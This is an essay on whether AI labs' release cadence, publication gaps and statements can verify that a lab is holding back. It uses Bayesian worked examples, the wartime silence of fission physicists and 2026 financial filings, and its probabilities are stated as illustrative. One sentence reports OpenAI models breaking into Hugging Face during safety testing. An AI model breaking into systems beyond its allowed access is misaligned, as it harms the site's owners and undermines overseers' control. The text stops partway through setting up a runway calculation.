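# Release Cadence and Silence as Evidence of Restraint by AI Developers

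## What a model release shows about a lab's work

An AI developer's release cadence is how often and how regularly it releases new models. Outsiders watch it closely because it is one of the few parts of a developer's work that they can observe. Those who want AI development to slow down also watch it because a change in cadence might be evidence of restraint, meaning a developer's deliberate choice not to train, scale up, use or release a system when it could. Outsiders mostly see such a choice only as something that didn't happen, which can have many causes.

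Suppose a lab that has released a new model every three months or so releases nothing for eight months, while still selling its older models. A rival must then decide whether to slow down too. If the lab has stopped training, the rival can slow down without falling behind, and both gain time for safety work. But if the lab is training as hard as before, and using its newest models to build their successors, a rival that slows down falls behind. A failed training run or a shortage of chips would also lead to eight months without a release.

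Outside observers faced a mild version of this in the summer of 2026. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the leading companies as "sort of paused" and compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, except that no formal agreement bound the companies. A month later, after several chief executives had called for a slowdown, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asked whether they were offering a safety pause or making a strategic retreat.

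Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On those figures, a company that misread a rival's eight months of silence could lose its entire lead.

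### From pre-training to general release

A model begins with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data. The run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and by August 2025 its cost was approaching $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Outsiders can see a company buying chips and building data centres, but not normally what the chips are computing, and companies prefer to keep that private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts early knowledge of a new pre-training run as sensitive business information that disclosure could give to competitors.

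In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Outsiders can't see this stage either. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most capable models of the day. This would create a record of the stage, but a rival would still need someone to show it to them.

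Testing is the first stage of a model's development that some outsiders regularly see. Developers check for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that many developers' safety policies centre on checks made before public release. METR, which carries out such evaluations itself, joined Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026 in a pilot scheme under which outside assessors work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the scheme, which has rules on publication and disclosure periods, so the assessors can know things for some time that the public does not. Occasionally a test becomes public by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing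 AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cited the incident as proof that high-risk behaviour can emerge before release.

Internal deployment comes next, often overlapping with the tests. The developer uses the model for its own work, including AI research, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Developers treat this as a separate stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups the company's safeguards under research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can spend weeks or months at this stage, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) allows for models that stay inside the company for their whole lifetime.

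Outsiders' ignorance matters most while a model is in internal use, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains where that ignorance comes from. Once a model is on the market, users report on it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it, whether or not its maker cooperates. Information about an internal model leaves the company only when the company chooses. Engineers can also retrain and adjust an internal model continuously, without a release cycle, so there may be no version number or launch date to count. The model may be more powerful in practice than anything customers get, since staff often work with versions that lack the usual refusals and that can change experimental code or launch training runs. Access ranges from the whole company to a few teams or executives, as Apollo Research observed, so an ordinary employee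 may not know what the best model can do.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to summarise the risks of using their models internally, every quarter, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) sets out a common standard for reports under all three. But according to Kwon and Casper, the two American laws keep the summaries confidential and provide no independent way to verify them. Regulators therefore learn only a little from the summaries, and rival developers learn nothing.

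Release means making a model available to people outside the developer, often in stages. Selected organisations get the model first, and everyone else gets it later or never. One reason for staging access is to let security firms find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The selected organisations learn a good deal about the model, while other people have to rely on what the developer publishes, which can be substantial. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in cyber capabilities, before releasing it.

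Only general release lets anyone with an account test the developer's claims. Even then, testing shows only that the lab could build a model at least this capable, with these filters in place, by some date before the launch. It doesn't show what the lab has built since.

### Four ways of holding back

A developer can show restraint at several of these stages, and there were examples in 2026. It can hold off on training, as Anthropic did when it moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. It can decline to scale up. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while smaller-scale training continued. A developer can also decline to use a model internally, as OpenAI did in July when it temporarily suspended access to a model built for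 long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the model had failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Finally, a developer can train a model and use it internally but decline to release it.

| Kind of restraint | What the developer gives up | What its release record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Not training | Starting or continuing a training run | Nothing at the time; possibly a gap months later |
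| Not scaling up | A larger run, while smaller ones go on | Nothing directly; later models may improve less than expected |
| Not using internally | Its own staff's and systems' use of the model | Nothing |
| Not releasing | Sales and outside use | That no release has occurred, though not why |

A release record is direct evidence only of a lab's decisions about release. A lab can stop all training and still release models it has already finished for months, so its cadence would look normal throughout the pause. A lab can also train at full speed, use every new model for its own research and release nothing, which would look like caution to outsiders. Existing products also make a pause harder to see. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, noted that the delay did not change the availability of the company's current models, so customers had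 no change to notice.

Some news coverage confused delaying training with delaying release. Amodei had written of delaying pre-training, and Lotz (2026) reported it as such in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The summary line of CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described it as a six-week delay of the model's release, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters for verification because a halt to releases is visible as soon as the next model fails to arrive on time, whereas a six-week delay to pre-training would show up, if at all, many months later, as a launch six weeks behind an unannounced date.

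### Three kinds of silence, and who acts on them

"Silence" is an equally loose word. A lab may release no products, publish no research papers, or make no statements about its work, and it can do any one of these without the others. Each is a form of silence, whatever the lab's reason for it.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard at the leading school mathematics competition. The company did not plan to release that model for months, according to AI Frontiers, so anyone judging the lab only by its product launches would have underestimated it. A lab's statements can be just as informative as its releases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and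 exploit them without a person guiding each step. The pauses of 2026 also became public because the companies spoke about them.

A lab that doesn't release a model tends not to publish a safety report either. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, it planned to publish its safety reports alongside each new model launch, The Decoder reported. Without a launch, that occasion for publishing a report doesn't arise.

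Rivals use a lab's public record to set their own pace and sometimes their own safety standards. The same OpenAI policy lets the company adjust its requirements if, for example, another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A rival that kept such a model for internal use might never trigger this clause, because OpenAI might not know about the model. But openness can also speed up a race. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors might feel compelled to accelerate their own research.

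Governments have to decide which companies to inspect, what to require of them and whether to propose limits to other countries. A company that says little about its work gives them little information for these decisions. Under a federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, officials could demand code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask.

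Investors want to know whether a delay will make the company lose its market. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its pause. Shareholders may have admired the caution, or they may have concluded that it would cost very little. The second explanation would make the pause weaker evidence of sacrifice.

The public, including schools, employers and hospitals, uses released models to judge how soon it must adapt. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from AI Futures, argues that a wide gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand it and react. If that is right, withholding a model for safety also has a drawback, because people relax when they see nothing new.

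### The argument from revenue

One argument could resolve these difficulties, at least for companies. It contrasts them with state programmes, in which a government funds and directs AI development for its own use and doesn't need customers.

1. AI companies need revenue to pay for their work.
2. To keep earning it, they must keep releasing models.
3. The models they release reveal what they are able to build.
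4. A state programme needs neither the revenue nor the releases.
5. Outsiders can therefore confirm a company's restraint more easily than a state's.

Outsiders can judge whether a company has held back both from what it releases and from a long silence. While the company keeps selling, each release shows what it can build, so if it claimed to have stopped at a certain level, selling something better would expose the claim as false. If it stops releasing models but keeps training them in secret, it bears the cost without earning anything from the results, and it cannot afford that for long. A government can hide its work without losing customers, so its silence is weaker evidence that it has stopped.

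Some evidence supports the idea that holding back is expensive. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead, and Lotz reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged competitive costs. However, companies benefit from making their caution look costly. A lab may also have money that does not depend on its next launch. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 followed an offering that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and a company with that much money could stay quiet for a good while. The third premise is also open to challenge, because a released model shows only the minimum its maker can do.

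The comparison with states matters in practice because companies cite it when they explain how much they will hold back. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That worry is harder to settle if nobody can tell whether a state programme has stopped. But a company's restraint could be easier to confirm than a government's and still be too hard for a rival to confirm from eight months of silence.

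## How much can be inferred from silence

A rival who sees a lab go quiet usually has some view already of what the lab is doing, formed from its past conduct, its finances and its promises. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which the silence should change that view. When there are two explanations to compare, the rule takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

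The prior odds are the ratio of two explanations' probabilities before the silence, and the posterior odds are that ratio after taking the silence into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the silence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a rival initially thinks a training pause and covert work are equally probable, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Covert work here means development that continues while the developer hides it or lets others believe it has stopped. If silence is three times as probable under a pause, the posterior odds are 3 to 1 in favour of a pause. If silence is equally probable under both, the odds stay at 1 to 1 however long it lasts.

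The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is true only in some cases. Stephens (2011) pointed out in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that astronomers, archaeologists, biologists and doctors commonly draw conclusions from failing to find evidence. Downey, in *Absence of Evidence*, uses unicorns as an example. People have explored most of the world's land, so Downey estimates a 99% chance that they would have found unicorns if any existed. Finding none is then 100 times as probable if unicorns don't exist as it is if they do.

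An essay on the forum LessWrong, *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, compares a missing bus with a missing confession. If buses normally come often, half an hour without one is good evidence that the line isn't running, but a minute without one is almost none. A suspect's failure to confess is weak evidence of innocence, because guilty people often keep quiet too. Likewise, an AI lab's silence could be strong or weak evidence that it has stopped work, depending on whether it would be releasing models if it were still working.

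### A company silent for six months

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. A company that used to release models regularly has released nothing for six months. It may have paused training, which is the kind of restraint at issue here. It may instead be working covertly, or working much as before but delayed by an ordinary problem such as a failed training run. Before the silence, an observer gave these explanations probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, respectively.

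The observer then estimates how probable six months of silence would be under each hypothesis. A company that had paused would very probably be silent (0.9). A company working covertly would probably still be selling something new because it needs the money, so its chance of silence is 0.2. A company working as usual would seldom be delayed for so long (0.05). Multiplying each prior by the corresponding chance of silence gives 0.18, 0.04 and 0.03, which total 0.25. Dividing each product by 0.25 gives the posteriors.

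| Explanation | Prior | Chance of silence if the company needs sales | Posterior | Chance of silence if it has outside funding | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Covert work | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary delay | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

If a developer needs sales, silence is 4.5 times as likely during a pause as during covert work. If investors will pay for years of work without a product, a developer working covertly can stay silent, and its chance of silence rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The likelihood ratio between a pause and covert work then falls to about 1.1, so the observer can rule out an ordinary delay with some confidence but can hardly tell a pause from a secret project.

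A state programme that never releases anything is silent whether it has paused, is working in secret or is behind schedule. Because the probability of silence is 1 under each explanation, the posteriors equal the priors of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and another year of silence would not change them.

Priors matter for companies too. A more suspicious rival might start with probabilities of 0.1 for a pause, 0.4 for covert work and 0.5 for an ordinary delay. Even if the rival accepts that the company needs sales, its posteriors are 0.46, 0.41 and 0.13. Two governments with different priors could therefore agree about everything they had observed and still disagree about whether the company had paused.

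If a company working covertly would still need to sell something, silence is evidence against covert work, but continued releases are not. Suppose the company in the example does release a model during the six months. The probability of a release is 0.1 under a pause, 0.8 under covert work and 0.95 under ordinary work. The probability of a pause therefore falls to 0.03, while the probability of covert work rises only from 0.20 to 0.21. The company might be selling modest models to pay for a much stronger one that it keeps to itself.

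If outside funding lets covert developers go silent, a release cuts the probability of covert work to 0.06, because a company hiding its work would probably have released nothing. Silence, however, is no longer very reassuring. A stronger need for revenue makes silence more reassuring and releases less so, which means an observer can't cite that need to draw comfort from both.

### How long a silence has to last

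The figure of 0.05 for an ordinary delay comes from the simple assumption that a company releases models at random times, on average once every 60 days. The probability of no release in t days is then e^(−t/60). A company that has stopped releasing models is certain to be silent, so the likelihood ratio between stopping and carrying on as usual is 1 divided by that probability.

| Days of silence | Probability if nothing has changed | Likelihood ratio for "stopped releasing" |
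|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 42 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 120 | 0.14 | 7.4 |
| 180 | 0.05 | 20 |

Twelve days without a release are almost no evidence of a stop. An observer who initially thinks business as usual is three times as likely as a stop needs about 66 days of silence before the two are equally likely. In this model, a release also becomes no more likely as time passes, so after 60 days without one, the chance of another 60 days without one is still 0.37.

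The calculation so far leaves out the finished models that a company can keep releasing after it stops training. If these last 120 days at its usual release rate, again as an illustration, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 for those 120 days. It then takes another 180 days of silence to reach 20. The observer therefore becomes confident about ten months after the company decides to stop, by which time it could have started training again.

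Even then, a pause as short as Anthropic's six-week delay could be due to chance, because half of the ordinary gaps at this rate last more than six weeks. Withholding a finished model affects releases immediately, so a silence in its early months is better evidence of a choice not to release than of a choice not to train.

This model treats releases as random, but companies plan launches months ahead, respond to competitors and sometimes put out several models in a week. Regular releases make silence informative sooner. If a company had always released its next model between 50 and 70 days after the last, 12 days of silence would not be evidence of a change, but 75 days would show that something had changed. When releases are bunched, silence takes longer to become informative. Suppose three-quarters of gaps average 20 days and the rest average 180. The overall average is still 60 days, but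 the chance that a gap lasts more than 180 days almost doubles, to 0.09, and the likelihood ratio drops from 20 to about 11.

An observer watching a whole industry is also more likely to see a long gap by chance. Five companies that each release every 60 days on average together produce about 30 gaps a year. Even if none of them has changed anything, there is a 78% chance that at least one gap will last more than 180 days. Someone who picks out the quietest company after the fact and applies the 0.05 figure to it will mistake chance gaps for deliberate pauses.

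Companies can also learn what observers are counting. If rivals became suspicious after 180 days without a release, a company with something to hide could release a small update on day 150. Counting only substantial new models would help, though someone would then have to judge what was substantial.

### The physicists who stopped publishing

The best-known inference from silence concerned scientific papers rather than products. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process physicists named fission. If each split released more neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of a chain reaction in 1933, wanted scientists outside the dictatorships to keep such work to themselves. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart used letters,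 cables and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

Szilard had little success at first. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered the suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, promising to send a cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

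At the end of March, after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a Washington laboratory that had been studying neutrons promised to take part.

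The French refused because they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact without precedent, and anyone who did might lose the credit, and then the research money, to someone who didn't. They had also heard of a news release that seemed to show the main facts were already coming out in America. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. According to Weart, this paper set off officially supported research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

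Szilard had failed to persuade other physicists to withhold papers on fission, but when war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany started withholding them, along with anything else of possible military use. American physicists went on publishing for several more months, with a growing number of exceptions. In February 1940 Szilard held back a paper showing that a reactor would probably work. That spring a senior colleague persuaded Fermi, who thought secrecy absurd, to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and is therefore suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. In May Louis Turner at Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that reactors could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

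In June the *Physical Review* nevertheless printed a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of the first step towards plutonium. McMillan and Abelson had not noticed the connection with fission, but others had, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a new subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send it all papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks the subcommittee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject and let through only what it judged harmless. The government took no part. In April, when Szilard raised the matter with the official uranium committee, an admiral attending as an observer had suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

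Physicists needed publications for much the same reason AI companies need sales, and the organisers of the secrecy knew it. Szilard proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up the chance to make a name for themselves. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Both measures made it easier to stay silent, as outside funding does for the company in the example.

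### Flyorov's inference

In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Flyorov trained as an engineer for bomber aircraft. He also tried to revive Soviet work on fission, which had stalled. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he argued for it at a seminar in Kazan and in 1942 wrote to his former superior, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, but Kurchatov did not reply.

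Flyorov still had access to recent issues of foreign journals, but the articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from them, according to Scientific Russia's short biographical article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Linda Hall Library, a science library, puts the gap at two years and includes Britain and Germany as well as the United States. Flyorov concluded that the missing authors were secretly working on a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union start its own programme.

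American physicists did not reply to Flyorov and Petrzhak's paper on their discovery, and this silence may also have affected Soviet opinion. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, cites Kurchatov's biographer Golovin as saying that it helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

There is little evidence that Stalin read Flyorov's letter and ordered a bomb, as popular accounts often claim. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013), a history of the role of Flyorov's institute in the Soviet bomb project, reports that nobody knows what became of his original letters to the government. One did reach Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defence Committee. However, by October 1941, six months before Flyorov wrote to Stalin, Soviet intelligence had already obtained stronger evidence in a report by Britain's MAUD Committee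 concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible.

One specialist had drawn the right conclusion from the empty journals, but Rudolf Peierls thought it unclear whether his letter alone would have made any difference. Peierls, who had helped to show in secret in 1940 that a bomb was possible, was reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet project in The New York Review of Books in 1995. The Soviet government needed documents, and even the stolen report did not settle the matter, because Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the British had planted it. Work on the project began in earnest only in the spring of 1943.

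### Why Flyorov was right, and what else could have emptied the journals

Flyorov was right about all three countries. Britain and the United States were working on a bomb by 1942, and Germany had assigned physicists to a fission project in September 1939, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

Flyorov's evidence was unusually good. Fission had been the most exciting subject in physics, and Fermi had supposed in early 1939 that every nuclear laboratory was working on it. Even at a deliberately low assumed rate of one American paper a month, the waiting-time calculation gives a chance of less than one in three billion of finding none between June 1940 and April 1942. A few harmless papers did get past Breit's subcommittee, but something had clearly happened. Flyorov also knew the field well enough to see that physicists had not run out of questions.

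Many separate laboratories had also stopped publishing at the same time. One group may stop because its equipment breaks or its leader falls ill, but such accidents don't affect a whole field in several countries at once. The silence had to have a common cause, though a secret bomb programme was only one possibility.

Lost mail doesn't explain the silence, because the journals themselves arrived. The bookseller's blog suggests a political reason, which might explain why no American answered a Soviet paper in 1940, when Stalin had a non-aggression pact with Hitler. But politics doesn't explain why Americans stopped publishing results for one another.

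War work is a more serious alternative explanation, because physicists who leave their laboratories to build radar sets or clear mines also stop writing about uranium. Peierls noted that Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most physicists had joined the war effort. A Soviet journal printed the first half of a review of fission by Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton that year, and the second half did not appear until 1983. An American who read Soviet journals in early 1942 and reasoned as Flyorov did would have wrongly inferred a Soviet bomb project. War work explains the American silence less well, because that silence began in mid-1940 and the United States did not enter the war until December 1941.

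Precaution is harder to rule out as an explanation. British, French and German scientists were withholding anything that might have military uses, whether or not anyone planned to build it. In the United States, the silence came before the bomb programme. When Breit's subcommittee began its work in the summer of 1940, the government's uranium committee was nearly inactive, and the physicists were hiding results they feared Germany might use. Flyorov's conclusion about the Americans was correct by April 1942, but it would have been wrong in the summer of 1940.

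Suppose, for illustration, that Flyorov began with probabilities of 0.2 for a secret bomb programme, 0.3 for war work or precaution without such a programme, and 0.5 for normal research. Suppose also that the chance of empty journals was 0.9 with a bomb programme, 0.3 with war work or precaution, and practically zero with normal research. From the journals alone, he could then raise his probability of a bomb programme to 0.67 and all but rule out normal research. There would still be a 0.33 probability of war work or precaution without a bomb programme.

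Earl Warren, the future governor of California, misread silence that same winter, when he testified about Japanese Americans at a congressional hearing in San Francisco in February 1942. Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on reasoning, recounts that when a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage, Warren called this lack "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that saboteurs were waiting for the right moment. But the absence of sabotage was certain if there were no saboteurs, and a plot could not make it any more likely, so the likelihood ratio could not favour a plot. Flyorov's reasoning avoids this error because physicists with no secret work to hide would have kept publishing. Silence can raise the probability of covert work only if some innocent explanation makes silence improbable, as ordinary work does in the example of the AI company.

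An inference like Flyorov's would rest on much less evidence if it were about a single AI company. The company's management could stop releases for many mundane reasons, and outsiders don't know which model should have come next. A closer parallel would be several competing labs that all stopped publishing on one promising technique but kept publishing on everything else. That would be strong evidence of a common cause, though the cause might be an agreement to hold back, commercial secrecy or a government's request.

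The physicists' silence partly worked. German scientists made their own measurement of carbon, got it wrong and turned to a form of hydrogen so rare that they never obtained enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. But silence could hide the figure and still reveal that the physicists were hiding something. An AI developer that goes silent out of caution runs the same risk, because a rival who draws the conclusion Flyorov drew from the journals has a reason to speed up.

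## Whether AI companies must keep releasing models

In the example of the company that was silent for six months, the silence was reassuring only because a developer working covertly would soon need money from sales. The argument from revenue also assumes that AI companies must keep releasing models. This assumption combines three claims: a company must sell something, it must sell its best model, and it must release new models often. A company could be under pressure to do one of these but not the others. Restraint here means choosing not to release a model. The financial figures that became public in 2026 make it possible to estimate what that choice costs and how soon the cost would affect a company.

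### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge for notes that had risen in value. The operating loss was only $693 million, and the business generated $3.9 billion in cash.

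Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but its costs rose faster, turning a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to computing capacity rented at short notice. Revenue covered 97% of the roughly $17.6 billion Anthropic spent that quarter.

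OpenAI's sales covered a much smaller share of its costs, 38% in 2025. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), but it spent $34 billion in 2025, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. 赵 (2026), in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, put the operating loss at $20.9 billion, or about $8 billion without non-cash costs such as shares for staff and computing credits from Microsoft.

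The same accounts suggest that covert work costs a company more than a real pause. OpenAI spent $34 billion, including $19.2 billion on research and development. If it had spent nothing on research and kept all its customers, it would have nearly broken even, with $14.8 billion of spending against $13.1 billion of revenue. If it had only pretended to pause and kept spending on research, its costs would still have exceeded its revenue by $20.9 billion.

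In practice, a pause would save less than that. Kedrosky (2026) pointed out in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its agreements to rent computing power. The company would therefore keep paying for chips it no longer used for training, which would give it a reason to use them for something else.

These agreements are also the best evidence that the two companies must sell something. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. OpenAI has promised to invest about $600 billion by 2030, according to 杨's *OpenAI财务数据* (2026). Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, privately questioned whether the company could pay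 for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster.

Anthropic held $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, by Kedrosky's count. Its share offering in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total of $212 billion is less than a quarter of what the company has promised to spend. The rest has to come from customers, or from lenders and shareholders who expect it to have customers. But the payments are spread over years, while a rival trying to interpret a silence is considering a period of months.

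### How quickly an old model loses its customers

A company could also try to keep selling its existing models without releasing new ones. How long that would work depends on how soon customers leave for something better, which they can do easily. Kedrosky noted that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, mostly through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. These customers can switch to a rival without waiting for a subscription to run out. Executives told Axios that their IT departments were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch. According to Nolan, Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, so its revenue could fall sharply if a few of them left.

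The lead among AI companies has changed often. According to Axios, OpenAI looked unbeatable until autumn 2025, when Google's Gemini models overtook it and won some of its consumer business. By spring 2026 Anthropic had passed OpenAI in sales to businesses, and OpenAI then narrowed the gap in coding.

Schneier and Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that a leading model loses its value within months, leaving its maker little time to earn back the cost of training. Free competitors shorten that time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) gave the leading models of each period the same tests to see how long open models, which anyone can download and run, took to match closed ones. Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six.

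However, customers do not switch models as fast as test scores change. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work even though an open model, Kimi K3, scored higher on their tests. They attributed this partly to the products Anthropic had built around its model and partly to the tests being an imperfect guide to real work.

Falling behind for a few months slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter, but its revenue kept rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, described the quarter as a rough patch in which users disliked several of the company's new models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Revenue still grew by about 45% in three months, after more than doubling the quarter before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reported slower growth. This evidence is limited because the whole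 market was expanding and Anthropic kept releasing models throughout. Nobody has yet seen what happens to a leading lab that releases nothing for half a year while its rivals keep releasing models.

According to Kedrosky, who described Anthropic as racing against churn, the prospectus shows that more than 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months. But 80% is a pessimistic estimate of the sales Anthropic would lose if it went six months without a new model. When it releases a better Claude, many of its customers switch from the old one, so the old model's revenue falls even though those customers stay with the company. Some of them would have kept using the old model if no new one had appeared.

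The frequency of releases has also varied too much for any particular pace to be necessary for a company's survival. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 213 days on average from 2022 to 2024, the period that Cloutier and colleagues call early scaling. The average fell to 120 days in the next period and to 51 days in the current one. Companies sped up as competition increased, and they could presumably slow down again if their competitors did.

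Anthropic appears to believe that it must keep releasing models. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that the company will not slow development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to "close the loop", meaning to use its models to build better ones. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus (Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages), so such a warning is weak evidence of how soon the harm would come. OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its share offering in 2027.

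### How long Anthropic could last without a new model

The published figures allow a rough calculation of how long Anthropic's cash would last if it released nothing new from December 2026 but kept selling its existing models and spending on research, as a company working covertly would. The calculation needs several assumptions, some of which are guesses.

- **Cash.** Anthropic starts with $212 billion. This assumes that it received everything the share offering raised and that its other cash has not changed since June. The prospectus allowed existing shareholders to sell shares too, so the true figure may be lower.
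- **Revenue.** Sales start at $5.7 billion a month, a third of the third-quarter total.
- **Lost customers.** Revenue falls by a fixed percentage each month. The rates of 5% and 10% are guesses. A rate of 24% removes about four-fifths of revenue in six months, which is the pessimistic estimate above.
- **Steady costs.** In the first version, spending stays at the third-quarter rate of $5.9 billion a month.
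- **Higher costs.** In the second, it rises to $100 billion a year: the $70 billion of computing due in the next twelve months and a guess of $30 billion for everything else.
- **Full commitments.** In the third, spending is $100 billion in the first year and $195 billion a year after that. This assumes that the remaining $825 billion of commitments falls due evenly over the following five years, which is another guess.
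- **No help.** Anthropic earns no interest, borrows nothing, sells no more shares and saves nothing on computing as customers leave.

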